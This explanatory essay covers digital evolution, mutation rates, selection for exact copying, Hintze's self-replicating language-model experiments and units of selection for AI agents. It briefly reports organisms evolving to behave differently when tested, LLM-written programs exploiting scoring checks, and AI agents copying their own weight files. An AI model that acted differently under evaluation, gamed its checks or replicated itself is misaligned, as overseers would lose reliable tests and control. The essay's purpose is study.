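Ofria's experiment is good evidence that selection can produce organisms that behave differently when tested. The report is first-hand but short, and it omits the number of runs and the measured replication rates. His two accounts also differ about what the organisms did. Other details in the collection are inexact too. It says the step counter stopped exactly at the end of the trail, but Grabowski and colleagues show that the organism turned round and retraced its steps.

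The collection cannot be used to estimate how common such outcomes are. Its organisers asked for anecdotes on mailing lists and published little more than a third of them, as "greatest hits", and nobody counted the experiments that went as planned. The authors still conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution. They may be right, especially since, as they point out, scientific papers usually leave out the failures that came before the final, successful version of an experiment. They suggest surveying researchers about how often their experiments surprise them.

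A sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), presents 26 anecdotes from several areas of machine learning, 16 of them newly documented. They show such behaviour in a wider range of systems, but they are again a selection.

Studies that count successes and failures are more informative. The step counter evolved in one population out of 50, while others evolved strategies that the researchers had expected. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) examined five scoring programs used in evolutionary searches where language models write the candidate programs. Three accepted candidates that skipped most of the task. In the worst run on a transaction-scheduling problem, the 69 highest-ranked programs all used the same exploit. Five scoring programs are too few to give a general rate, and the worst run is not typical. Still, the figures suggest that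 once an exploit scores well, selection can fill the top ranks with programs that use it.

Repeating a test does not necessarily expose an exploit. On another problem in the same study, a simulator calculated the cost of sending data across a network. It used the network data submitted with each candidate instead of the data the researchers had provided, so a candidate with altered data could appear far cheaper than it was. Running the simulator again gave the same low cost. The researchers could detect the exploit only by comparing the candidate's network with the real one.

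## Copying accuracy and the supply of variation

Ofria's organisms could get past his test only because some offspring differed from their parents. Copying errors produced those differences, but they also broke many working programs. Software can be copied with any level of accuracy, and an experimenter can eliminate copying errors in Avida by setting the mutation rate to zero. LaBar and colleagues point out that no living cell can copy its genome this reliably, because even the best copying enzymes make mistakes.

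### Mutations per genome

Copying accuracy is the share of offspring identical to their parent. Ofria, Adami and Collier, in *Selective Pressures on Genomes in Molecular Evolution*, calculate it from the length of the genome, L, and the chance R of an error in each instruction copied:

copying accuracy = (1 − R)^L

Biologists more often report U, the average number of errors per offspring, also called mutations per genome. U equals R × L plus the average number of insertions and deletions. If errors occur independently, accuracy is roughly e^(−U). For the Avida ancestor in the EQU experiments, U is 0.225, so about 80 percent of its offspring are exact copies.

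Many errors do no harm. If a fraction ν of them are harmless, the chance that an offspring works as well as its parent rises to

(1 − R + νR)^L

Errors that replace one instruction with another alter about 12 percent of the ancestor's offspring but damage only about 4 percent, assuming that changes to its 35 idle instructions are harmless.

### The error threshold

If copying is too inaccurate, a population cannot keep its best program, even though that program reproduces fastest. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, explain why with two types. Type 1 leaves w₁ offspring, of which a fraction μ₁ are mutants. All of these mutants belong to type 2, which leaves fewer offspring, w₂, and loses a fraction μ₂ of them to lethal mutations. Type 1 persists only as long as it leaves more unmutated offspring than type 2 does:

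w₁(1 − μ₁) > w₂(1 − μ₂)

The error threshold is the mutation rate at which both types leave the same number of unmutated offspring. Suppose that type 1 leaves three offspring and type 2 leaves two, and that type 1 always loses twice as large a share of its offspring to mutation as type 2 does. The threshold comes when type 1 loses half of its offspring and type 2 loses a quarter, since both then leave 1.5 unmutated ones. Above that rate type 1 disappears, which biologists call an error catastrophe. The population survives as long as type 2 can replace itself, which here means losing no more than half of its offspring.

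The chemist Manfred Eigen, who discovered the threshold in 1971, considered a long genome with one best sequence and treated all other sequences as equally fit. Further mutations then cost the mutants nothing, so μ₂ is zero and the threshold is

w₁(1 − R)^L = w₂, or approximately R × L = ln(w₁ / w₂)

If the best program reproduces twice as fast as its mutants, it can withstand about 0.69 mutations per genome. That allows an error rate of 1.4 percent per instruction for a program of 50 instructions, but only 0.14 percent for one of 500. The best program's share of the population falls gradually as errors increase. By the same equations, its share is 60 percent if 80 percent of its copies are error-free, 10 percent if 55 percent are, and zero if 50 percent are.

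Longer programs therefore need more accurate copying. Gupta, LaBar and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of genome size in asexual populations*, evolved Avida populations for 200,000 generations at six error rates, from 0.25 to 10 percent per instruction. At low rates, genomes grew longer, contained more essential instructions and performed more functions. When the researchers swapped the highest and lowest rates halfway through, the long genomes shrank and the short ones grew. At the lowest rate, 87 percent of new functions followed an insertion in one of the previous 20 ancestors, and 60 percent followed a deletion. The researchers concluded that an insertion usually supplied spare code first, and later mutations turned it into a new function. More accurate copying produces fewer variants but lets a population keep longer programs, which have more room for new functions.

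### Eight mutation rates in Tierra

Ray looked for the highest mutation rate that Tierra's organisms could withstand. He ran the system at eight rates for 500 million steps each, under conditions that favoured small organisms. At the highest rate, mutation affected every organism in each generation. Each lower rate was half the one before, down to one organism in 128.

Communities often died out at the two highest rates, though some lasted the full 500 million steps. Programs shrank fastest at the next rate, one in four, and more slowly at each lower rate. At one in four, Ray saw no risk of extinction, and programs could reach their minimum of 22 to 30 instructions within 300 million steps.

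The widest variety of sizes coexisted, and for the longest time, at rates of one in eight and one in 16, rather than at the rate that shrank programs fastest. Many of the smaller organisms were parasites, so Ray took this variety as a sign of a richer ecology.

About one in five offspring of Avida's ancestor is a mutant, a rate between Ray's one in four and one in eight. But a Tierran organism of 22 instructions is more vulnerable to mutation, because it has hardly any instructions to spare, whereas most of the Avida ancestor's instructions are idle.

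### Survival of the flattest

A program can also withstand more errors if fewer of them do harm. Biologists picture fitness as a landscape in which similar genomes lie close together and fitter ones lie higher. A fast program that almost any mutation would ruin stands on a narrow peak, while a slower but more robust one stands on a broad, flat hill. In 2001 Claus Wilke and colleagues showed in Avida that the slower program can win, and called this "survival of the flattest".

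According to Caltech, where Wilke worked, the team evolved 40 pairs of populations from 40 ancestors, with a mutation rate four times as high in one population of each pair. In 12 pairs, the main genotype from the low-rate population replicated at least 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The team then made the two genotypes in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster one always won at low rates and the slower one at high rates.

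In a hypothetical example, program A replicates 1.5 times as fast as program B, but 60 percent of mutations are fatal to A and only 30 percent to B. Each program produces working offspring at a rate equal to its replication speed multiplied by e^(−hU), where h is the fraction of mutations that are fatal and U is the average number of mutations per copy.

| Mutations per genome (U) | Program A | Program B | Winner |
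|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.00 | A |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.86 | A |
| 1.35 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Neither |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | B |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.41 | B |

The two programs are equal when 0.3 × U = ln 1.5, which gives a critical rate of 1.35. This is the error threshold condition applied to two programs that need not be related, so *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* treats the error catastrophe as a special case of survival of the flattest.

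Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, repeated the competitions between the 12 pairs, each with one organism adapted to 0.5 mutations per genome and one adapted to two. Avida gives organisms slightly different random starting priorities so that they don't all reproduce at once. Wilke's team had used one set of priorities for all of a pair's competitions, while Comas and colleagues drew a new set each time. With new sets, the average critical rate rose from about 1.4 to 2.0, though for one pair it fell from about 3.5 to 0.5, and another pair gave no clear pattern. The slower organisms still won at high rates, so the main result held, but the original figures for individual pairs were unreliable.

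It is less clear how often this happens in nature. Comas and colleagues noted that RNA viruses, the obvious candidates because they mutate so much, usually have mutation rates of around one per genome or less, below most of the critical rates in Avida. Other researchers have reported the effect in RNA viruses, according to *Critical Mutation Rate has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size*.

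In Avida, higher mutation rates also produce programs that are more robust to mutation. Ofria, Adami and Collier evolved populations at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 mutations per genome, with 100 runs at each rate and a constant genome length of 100 instructions. At higher rates, a larger share of possible mutations did no harm. This share fell slowly at all three rates as idle instructions acquired functions that a mutation could destroy.

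### Selection for exact copying

In the experiments described so far, the experimenter set the mutation rate. If organisms can inherit different rates, selection acts on the rate as well. Copying errors do harm in every generation, whereas a useful mutation may take hundreds of generations to appear.

Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, first looked for the mutation rate that made Avida populations fittest in the long run. They rewarded 77 logic functions, kept genomes at 100 instructions and tried 15 constant rates from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per genome, with 50 runs of about 15,000 generations at each. Populations ended up fittest at about 4.6 mutations per genome, but during the first 50 generations the lowest rate gave the highest fitness.

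The researchers then let each organism inherit its parent's mutation rate with small random changes. Whether populations started at 10 or at 0.001, their rates ended far below the best rate of 4.6. Rates that started at 10 fell past 4.6 instead of settling there. Each rewarded function doubled an organism's speed, so we can measure fitness gains in doublings. Populations held at 4.6 gained the equivalent of about 48 doublings, compared with 15 for those that started at 10 and four for those that started at 0.001.

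A direct competition showed how strongly selection can favour exact copying. The researchers mixed organisms that were identical except that some copied themselves with 4.6 mutations per genome and the others with none. In all 50 runs, the exact copiers drove the others extinct in fewer than 40 generations. Only about 1 percent of offspring are exact copies at that mutation rate, so the mutating organisms lost many offspring to harmful changes before useful ones could arise.

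Exact copying does not always win. Clune and colleagues built simple artificial landscapes where they controlled how many harmful steps separated one peak from a higher one. With few or no harmful steps, populations evolved close to the best long-term mutation rate. When the valley of harmful steps was wide, their rates fell far below it. But even with a valley of moderate width, exact copiers took over in only two of 250 competitions against organisms with the best long-term rate, and lost 238. Selection therefore favours exact copying most strongly when useful mutations are rare or hard to reach. This can also reinforce itself, because organisms that mutate less take even longer to cross a valley.

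The best rate of 4.6 does not hold in every experiment. Gupta and colleagues found that populations became fittest at the lowest error rate. In their experiments, genomes could grow and runs lasted more than ten times as long as in the work that produced the 4.6 figure. Either difference may explain why the results disagree.

In living things, mutation rates do not fall to zero, partly because more accurate copying takes more time and energy. Selection for accuracy also weakens as errors become rare. The website of the LTEE, a long-running experiment with *E. coli* bacteria, describes a population whose mutation rate had risen to about 100 times normal. A mutant that halves this rate avoids half of the harm but still produces 50 times as many beneficial mutations as one that returns to normal, so the rate is more likely to fall in stages. A computer needs no extra time or energy to copy a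 file exactly, so nothing comparable stops the mutation rate of software from reaching zero.

### Five ways for a language model to reproduce

Hintze asked what this means for language models, which are programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned. Hintze distinguished five ways a model could reproduce and tested three. Other researchers had already shown that an AI agent can copy its weight file.

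| Method | What the offspring inherits | Source of variation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | All the weights, exactly | None | Replicates but cannot evolve |
| Writing a genome that trains a new model | The text of the genome | Errors in writing it out | Evolves |
| Copying the weights with random changes | Slightly altered weights | Changes made during copying | Dies out, stops mutating or improves a little |
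| Teaching a new model | The genome and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing out the genome | Copies the genome well and the knowledge poorly |
| Copying the weights and training the copy further | The weights and a set of training texts | Changes to the texts | Not tested |

In the second method, a small model receives the prompt "Let there be life!" and writes out its genome, a short computer program. The surrounding system, which Hintze calls the box, runs this program, which creates a new model and trains it on the genome until it can write the genome out itself. The box draws each character at random from the probabilities the model assigns, so a model that has not memorised its genome perfectly sometimes writes a wrong character, and these mistakes are the mutations. The box never edits a genome or specifies what an offspring will be.

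The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first ancestor's genome, which was 1,791 characters long. Over three generations, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and every mutation was fatal. One mutant, for example, saved its trained model under a name the box did not recognise. After Hintze added comments, which the computer ignores, a mutation changed "ever" to "evs." in one of them. The organism with this mutation could still reproduce, and all 20 of its offspring inherited the change.

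### From 5.5 to 92 percent

To see whether selection could improve copying, Hintze needed an ancestor that copied itself poorly and could mutate safely. The new ancestor's genome had 48 additional lines, or genes, which together set the size of the offspring's model and how it was trained. A damaged gene could change these settings without breaking the program. The ancestor trained its offspring so slowly that only about 5.5 percent were exact copies.

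The population consisted of 100 organisms, each with a budget of 40 trillion arithmetic operations. An organism used part of its budget for its own training and could use the rest to produce offspring, which took a trillion operations each. The ancestor's training took 15.6 trillion operations, leaving enough for 24 offspring. The box then drew the next generation at random from all the offspring.

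Copying accuracy rose from 5.5 to 92 percent in 16 generations. The population nearly died out in generations one to three, when only 7 to 12 of its 100 organisms could reproduce. Two mutations accounted for the improvement. Each deleted a line break, which merged two genes into one meaningless line and disabled both. The first mutation made the offspring's model slightly larger, and the second made it learn faster. The organism with the first mutation produced 12 exact copies among 21 offspring, and the one with both produced 21 among 25.

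The share of offspring that differed from their parent fell from about 95 percent to 8 percent. Offspring with errors usually could not reproduce, so accurate copiers left more descendants. Selection favored the copying errors that happened to improve accuracy, and as accuracy rose, fewer new errors occurred. The experiment had only one population, so the speed of the change may not be typical.

### The sterile mutant

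An earlier population of the same kind, by contrast, died out in generation 18. Instead of giving each organism a budget, Hintze had drawn the parents of each generation in proportion to how little compute they used to replicate. In generation 17, a mutant with ruined genes barely trained its model, so it replicated with almost no compute. It was drawn as a parent 99 times out of 100, and none of its offspring could replicate.

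The rule rewarded fast replication rather than the number of fertile offspring. The reward also had no limit: an organism that used a thousandth of the compute was a thousand times as likely to become a parent. Under the fixed budget, even an organism that used none of it for its own training could produce only 40 offspring, about 1.7 times the ancestor's 24. A sterile mutant could therefore waste places in the next generation, but could not take nearly all of them at once.

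### Varying only one part of the genome

Hintze also followed single lineages for hundreds of steps to find out what happens to parts of a genome that are not under selection. One genome contained 100 facts written as questions and answers. After 300 steps, copying errors had altered 26 of the facts, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly, down from 100 at the start.

Another lineage learned a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. Its strategy was a string of 64 letters in the genome. The program that trained each offspring deliberately changed about four of these letters per copy and taught the model to reproduce the rest of the genome faithfully. On average, 16 of an organism's 20 offspring were identical to it outside the strategy. Starting from a random strategy, the lineage played perfectly after 107 steps.

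This lineage kept its copying code accurate while its strategy varied, which avoided the usual conflict between accuracy and variation. But it did not have to compete with lineages that copied everything exactly, because Hintze's software always replaced the parent with the best-scoring offspring that could reproduce. The experiment therefore shows that this arrangement can produce adaptation, but does not show that selection would preserve it.

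### Twelve populations that stopped mutating

The third method makes lineages with different mutation rates compete. The model's weights are its genome, and the model writes a program that copies them and changes a few at random. The ancestor had 10,761 weights. Hintze tested four mutation rates, which changed an average of 0.03 to 1.1 weights per copy, and ran 100 populations at each rate for up to 5,000 generations. Selection favoured organisms that played the block game well.

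The ancestor handled half of the 80 trials correctly. Surviving organisms improved only to an average of 57 to 60 percent correct, and most populations at the highest mutation rate died out. Most of the text the model wrote was copying code, so most mutations with any effect damaged an organism's ability to reproduce.

Twelve populations at the highest rate survived because they stopped mutating. In each, the models had started writing a "#" in the line of code that changed the weights. Python does not run anything that follows this symbol on a line, so the program copied the weights unchanged. For 20 generations, every offspring had the same weights as its parent.

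Exact copying can give an organism a large advantage. If 30 percent of a mutating organism's offspring cannot reproduce, an exact copier leaves 1 / 0.7, or 1.43, times as many offspring that can. Each additional trial handled correctly multiplied fitness by 1.2, so the mutating organism would need to handle two more trials correctly than the exact copier to keep up.

Hintze tried to prevent this by giving every exact copy a fitness of zero. All 80 populations in that experiment died out, either because harmful mutations accumulated or because too few offspring differed from their parents.

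Hintze concludes that the evolution of such models may limit itself. The experiments support this for very small models that change their weights blindly. A method that made useful changes more often would reduce the advantage of exact copying, as smoother fitness landscapes did in the work of Clune and colleagues.

### What a real model loses when it teaches its offspring

The models in these experiments had at most 1.2 million weights and learned little besides their own genomes. For the fourth method, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion weights and is one of the smallest general-purpose language models. Its developers had trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. No genome could contain that much text, so the offspring had to learn from text its parent generated.

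Hintze first trained the parent to write out a suitable genome, because it was too small to devise one. The smallest model that wrote a working genome when asked had 27 billion weights. The genome's program then used the parent to generate text and trained a new model, which started with random weights, to make the same predictions as the parent.

After about a billion tokens, the offspring could copy the genome well, and most of its own offspring had working genomes. Its general knowledge developed much more slowly, and after two billion tokens it had recovered about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on seven standard tests. It was better at retaining the facts its parent predicted most confidently. Hintze expects each further generation to lose more, but measured only the first.

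Generating the text and training one such offspring took about two days on a rented H200 data-centre processor, or three days on a high-end consumer graphics card. With ten billion tokens, one offspring would take 10 to 16 days, and a population of 100 would take about four and a half years on one graphics card. More training might not close the gap either. One curve fitted to the results levels off at about 41 percent of the parent's advantage, though a straight line fits equally well.

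Exact copying of the weight file avoids both problems because it is fast and loses nothing. The easiest way for a capable model to reproduce therefore produces no variation.

### Selection without new variants

Exact copying ends the supply of new variants, but selection continues among those that already exist. When Ray switched mutation off and started a soup with organisms of 20 sizes, 12 of the sizes disappeared and no new ones arose.

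Consider two variants that copy themselves exactly, one of which leaves 5 percent more offspring. In each generation, the ratio of the better variant to the other grows by a factor of 1.05. If it starts at 1 percent of the population, the ratio is 1 to 99, and the two become equally common when

1.05^t = 99, so t = ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94 generations

| Generation | Share of the better variant |
|---|---|
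| 0 | 1% |
| 50 | 10% |
| 94 | 50% |
| 150 | 94% |
| 188 | 99% |

The population changes completely without a single copying error. In the Price equation, the inheritance term is zero because offspring never differ from their parents, so selection accounts for all of the change. Selection slows as the variants run out, and average fitness can rise by no more than 5 percent in total.

Starting with more variants raises this limit, but only slowly. If the variants' fitness follows a bell curve, the best of 100 is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. A hundred times as many variants therefore give only about one and a half times the improvement.

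Even when copying is exact, selection can leave more than one type of organism. When Ray paired Tierran organisms of 79 and 82 instructions, their numbers began to fluctuate chaotically after about 4 million steps, but neither had an advantage. The smaller organism had a clear advantage only when its competitor had 90 instructions. With mutation switched off in Avida, six species coexisted because each did better when it was rare.

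Switching off mutation, however, does not guarantee exact copying. Parasites in Tierra could scramble genomes even when Ray introduced no errors. LaBar and colleagues tested 170 randomly generated Avida programs that could reproduce. With mutation off, only the six shortest, each eight instructions long, copied themselves exactly. The others had flaws in their copying code that altered their offspring.

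If copying is exact, it cannot recreate a variant that has died out. When conditions change, selection can resume among the remaining variants, but it cannot bring back a lost one that would now do better. New variants have to come from outside the copying process, for example from a language model that rewrites programs or from people who redesign them.

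## What is being selected: program, group or owner

When a company runs more copies of an AI agent, that agent becomes more common, and the company may also gain a larger share of compute. To predict what will evolve, we need to know which of these successes drives the other. The unit of selection is the entity whose differences in reproductive success change a population. In digital organisms it can be a single instruction, a whole program or a group of programs. If programs have owners, the owner is another candidate.

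### What gets copied and what competes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses deer to illustrate the problem. Some deer have genes that make them faster. Parents pass on copies of these genes, which Richard Dawkins called replicators. He called the deer, which do the running, the genes' vehicles. In 1980 the philosopher David Hull pointed out that Dawkins's replicators had two roles, producing copies of themselves and influencing their own survival. Hull kept "replicator" for the first role and called whatever fills the second an "interactor". In this example, the deer are the interactors.

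The distinction between replicator and interactor makes little difference for a single digital organism, which is both. It matters when programs succeed or fail together, because the group is then the interactor even though genomes are still copied one at a time. It also matters for AI agents, because the replicator is a set of files but customers deal with the agent together with its owner's reputation, data and money.

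### The Price equation as a test

The Price equation splits a change in a population's average trait into selection and transmission, the differences between parents and their offspring:

ΔZ̄ = Cov(Z, W) + E_W(ΔZ)

The first part, selection, is positive if parents with more of the trait Z leave more offspring, W. We can therefore find out what is being selected by asking whose traits covary with the number of copies produced.

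According to *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, the entity under selection is whatever we list as the parents, indexed by i in Price's equation. The equation holds whether we list programs, groups or owners. Not every covariance represents selection, according to *Price's equation made clear*. A useless trait can covary with the number of offspring without affecting it, because the trait hitchhikes in the same genome as a useful one. We therefore also need experiments, such as removing the trait to see whether the advantage disappears.

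Sometimes the second part of the equation dominates. In long runs of Tierra that favoured no particular size, Ray saw chaotic periods in which no genotype bred true. Many programs could reproduce, but at the most chaotic times none produced offspring of even the same length as itself. During such periods a program's traits do not last long enough to become common, so it makes little sense to call the whole program the unit of selection.

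If the population consists of groups, we can also split the covariance:

Cov(Z, W) = covariance between groups + average covariance within groups

Suppose altruists help everyone in their group but have fewer offspring as a result, while cheats accept help and give none. In the table, a cheat always leaves one more offspring than an altruist in the same group, but both leave more offspring when their group has more altruists.

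| | Altruists | Cheats | Altruists' offspring | Cheats' offspring | Share of altruists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 8 | 2 | 32 | 10 | 80% → 76% |
| Group 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 20% → 11% |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 34 | 26 | 50% → 57% |

The share of cheats rises within both groups, but altruists become more common overall because the group with more of them grows faster. If we score an altruist as 1 and a cheat as 0, the covariance is +0.12 between groups and −0.05 within them, for a total of +0.07. The gain is temporary if the groups stay separate, since cheats eventually take over each one. Altruism lasts only if new groups keep forming in which altruists mostly meet other altruists.

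### Similar neighbours in Tierra

Ray attributed the cooperation of Tierra's social organisms to the genetic uniformity left by the hyperparasites. An organism's neighbours were probably close relatives with the same markers in the same places, so its jumps into their code would usually work. In a more varied population, many of those jumps would have failed.

This cooperation required the organisms to be similar, but they sacrificed almost nothing, since catching a neighbour's jump used no processor time. Their similarity probably also helped the cheats, because a method that worked on one social organism would work on most others.

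Little at the group level held cheats back, either. The slicer and the reaper acted only on individual programs. Groups did not divide into new groups, so a group without cheats could not produce others like itself.

### Who receives the help

*Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting* (Clune, Goldsby and colleagues, 2010) studied altruism in Avida. An organism could donate energy to a neighbour up to 100 times. Each donation took 5 units of energy from the donor and gave the recipient 50, which the recipient could use to run faster.

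Inclusive fitness theory, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton developed, predicts that selection will favour a gene for such help if

r × b > c

Here b is the benefit to the recipient, c is the cost to the donor, and r is relatedness, which measures how much more likely the recipient is than an average member of the population to carry the same gene. With these costs and benefits, r has to exceed 0.1.

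Each experiment used 50 populations of 3,600 organisms. When organisms could donate either to kin (a parent or offspring) or to a random neighbour, they evolved to make nearly 100 donations each to kin. They donated to random neighbours less often than they executed a control instruction that did nothing, so selection acted against indiscriminate help, even though neighbours on a grid tend to be related. One likely reason is that neighbours also compete for the same cells, which cancels some of the benefit of helping them.

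Avida's organisms reproduced sexually in this experiment, so an offspring might not inherit the donating instruction, and kinship was an imperfect guide to shared genes. When Clune and colleagues added an instruction that donated only to neighbours with fewer than 15 genetic differences, organisms executed it about 90 times each but donated to kin fewer than ten times.

The most accurate method should have been a "green beard", biologists' name for a gene that gives its carriers a visible mark and makes them help others who have it. The researchers added an instruction that donated only to organisms that had executed the same instruction at least once. To their surprise, it lost to donation by similarity. Organisms needed to donate only once to qualify for help, which put those that donated more at a disadvantage. When the researchers required 25, 50 or 100 donations to qualify, organisms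 evolved to make about that many and hardly any more, and at 100 the green beard beat donation by similarity.

A self-adjusting version of the donation instruction also won. It donated only to organisms that had made exactly the same number of donations as the donor, and it sustained high levels of altruism for thousands of generations. Donors and recipients differed in an average of 53 of their 100 instructions, so they were not close relatives and shared little except the donation instruction and how often they used it.

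In these experiments, the unit of selection is best described as the donating instruction together with how often an organism uses it. An organism loses energy by donating, but the instruction spreads if the energy goes to other organisms that use it equally often. Versions that donate once and versions that donate a hundred times are effectively different replicators, and the original green beard failed because it did not distinguish between them.

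Clune and colleagues suggest why help for relatives resists cheating without such a precise test. A cheat first displaces the close relatives that still help it. It then receives help only from its own descendants, who give little, so more distant relatives that still help each other can outcompete the cheats. They did not test this thought experiment separately. *Suicidal selection*, a study of programmed cell death in Avida, also found that it matters which organisms count as kin. It reports that cheats can benefit from an organism's death if too many others count as its kin, but if too few do, the help misses mutants that carry the same gene.

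Biologists still argue about inclusive fitness theory. Some recent papers propose replacing inclusive fitness with "folk inclusive fitness", partly on the grounds that inclusive fitness fails to predict selection at the level of the organism. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, attribute these objections to misunderstandings. The Avida results do not depend on who is right, because the researchers could directly count how often organisms used each instruction.

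### Groups with sterile cells

A group becomes a stronger candidate for the unit of selection when its members can no longer function without one another. In *Task-switching costs promote the evolution of division of labor*, Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues (2012) penalised digital organisms for switching between tasks. When the penalty was high, organisms specialised, and many lost the ability to perform tasks without other members of their group.

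Two years later, Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) studied an even greater sacrifice in *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis*. Most cells in a multicellular animal are somatic, meaning they work for the body but leave no descendants in the next generation of animals. The researchers asked whether such cells would evolve if useful work damaged the genome.

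One experiment used software based on Avida, with 400 groups called multicells. Each multicell began as one cell and grew to as many as 25. Its cells collected resources by performing logic functions. When a multicell had 500 units of resources, the system picked one of its eligible cells at random to found a new multicell, which replaced an existing one. Performing any function except NOT could cause mutations in the cell. A cell could execute an instruction that permanently excluded it and its offspring cells from founding a multicell.

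When work caused no mutations, excluded cells stayed rare. At the mutation level that favoured them most, they made up an average of 72 percent of cells and did 99 percent of the damaging work. An excluded cell performed about 64 damaging functions on average, while an eligible cell performed fewer than one. At the highest mutation levels, the work was so destructive that cells stopped doing it, and excluded cells became less common again.

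Some cells took on most of the damaging work while they could still found multicells, and their descendants later became sterile by excluding themselves from that role. To test whether this division of labour mattered to the evolution of sterility, Goldsby and colleagues spread the damage evenly over the eligible cells, so that concentrating the work in a few cells no longer protected the others. Only 6 percent of cells then excluded themselves.

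A cell that stops excluding itself has a better chance of founding the next multicell. The researchers created such defectors by disabling the self-exclusion instruction in some cells of evolved populations. The defectors became more common at first, then died out. They had an advantage over other cells in a mixed multicell, but a multicell founded by a defector passed on more damaged genomes. In the Price equation, defection had a positive covariance with reproduction within groups and a larger negative covariance between groups.

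Starting each multicell from a single cell helped selection between groups outweigh selection within them. The cells in a multicell begin as close relatives, so there is little variation for selection within the group to act on. Tierra's clusters had no single-cell stage.

However, the experimenters divided the population into multicells, decided when a multicell could reproduce and made each new one start from a single cell, so evolution produced the sterile workers but not the groups. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, note that organisms in systems such as Tierra and Avida generally do not form lasting associations that become new kinds of entity.

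Experimenters can also choose the groups directly. Knoester, McKinley and Ofria made populations in Avida compete as groups, and the organisms evolved to elect a leader. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* describes a similar experiment with flour beetles, in which Michael Wade repeatedly picked either the largest or the smallest groups to found new ones. After nine rounds, the groups selected for large size averaged 178 beetles, and those selected for small size averaged 20.

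### Tapes Together Strong

Cooperation can also evolve when programs meet at random and nobody selects groups. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) started with 16,384 programs, each made of 32 random bytes of machine code for the Z80, an early microprocessor. In every round, the system paired up the programs, joined each pair into a shared loop of memory, and ran both programs at once. To reproduce, a program had to overwrite its partner with its own code. Programs that could do this arose by themselves.

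Each program received 24 units of energy per round, and every instruction it executed used one unit. Its chance of executing the next instruction equalled its share of the pair's energy, so the program with more energy ran faster. An instruction called STEAL took energy from the partner but lost 20 percent of it in the transfer.

The shortest efficient replicator that the researchers could write needed 11 instructions. If a program spends 11 units on copying and each theft takes 16, one round changes its energy as follows:

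| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | +13 | −3 |
| Program steals | +25.8 | +9.8 |

A program does better by stealing no matter what its partner does, but two programs that steal from each other end up with less than two that don't. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Standard models predict that stealing will take over when partners are random and programs have no memory of past encounters, but it stayed rare in the main experiments.

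Jha and colleagues offer starvation as one explanation for why there were so few thieves. If a thief steals with every copying instruction, the pair's 48 units can run out before it finishes copying. By their formula, this happens once each theft exceeds about 17 units. But their data only partly support this explanation. In one set of runs, thieves made up 7.5 percent of the population when each theft took 24 units and 30 percent when it took 64. Making theft more efficient also did not clearly increase the number of thieves, so the loss of energy alone cannot explain why they were rare.

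A simpler model suggests that the order of events matters. Thieves take over if reproduction depends on the energy programs have after stealing, but programs that do not steal take over if it depends on their energy beforehand. When the researchers let the order evolve too, programs that did not steal won as long as mutual theft reduced the total energy or left it unchanged, and they kept a substantial share of the population even when mutual theft increased it.

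Kinship could also explain the cooperation. When a program overwrites its partner, the new copy keeps whatever energy the partner had left. A program that steals energy before copying itself therefore leaves its offspring with less, and one that steals afterwards takes energy from its own copy. Jha and colleagues describe the result as cooperation without assortment, meaning that cooperators were no more likely than other programs to be paired with cooperators. That is true when two programs first meet, but after one overwrites the other, the partners are related.

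"Cooperation" here means only not stealing. The programs still destroyed their partners by overwriting them, so these results concern how programs treat a shared energy supply rather than how they treat each other in general.

Only the last experiment rewarded programs with energy for doing tasks. Programs received energy without doing a task only while their reserve was below a set share of the maximum, 25 percent in the harshest version. To accumulate more, a program had to add two numbers correctly. It could add a constant to its own input (the solo task) or add its input to its partner's (the joint task). If both partners did the solo task, each received 120 units of energy. If both did the joint task, each received 144. If they did different tasks, the program that did the solo task received 168 and the other received 48.

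This is another prisoner's dilemma, but the programs evolved to favour the joint task and largely stopped doing the solo one. Theft rose for a while, then fell. Programs solved fewer tasks when free energy was more plentiful, and they solved the joint task more often when they met only their neighbours. When they had to evolve a way to share their inputs, their success at the joint task fell sharply and they did more solo work.

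Cooperation therefore depended on energy being scarce, theft being wasteful, methods of reproduction evolving, and programs having easy access to their partner's information. When energy supplies were very unequal, only populations with local interactions stayed rich and complex. The rules for free energy also mattered, since stealing spread through much of the population in a variant that gave none to programs with more than half of the maximum reserve.

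### When a program has an owner

Suppose that owners A and B each have ten machines, and each machine runs one agent. A develops a new type of agent that does the same work more cheaply and installs it on four machines. B buys a copy. Because B also has cheaper electricity, it can afford to take over two of A's machines. A period later, both owners have replaced most or some of their old agents:

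| | A's new agents | A's old agents | B's new agents | B's old agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| After | 7 | 1 | 7 | 5 |

The new type has grown from 20 to 70 percent of all agents and now runs on both owners' machines, but the share held by the owner who introduced it has fallen from 50 to 40 percent.

All 14 new agents are copies of A's original four. We can apply the Price equation to this example in three ways:

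| What counts as a parent | Trait | Selection | Transmission | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent | Being of the new type | +0.50 | 0 | +0.50 |
| An agent | Working for A | +0.25 | −0.35 | −0.10 |
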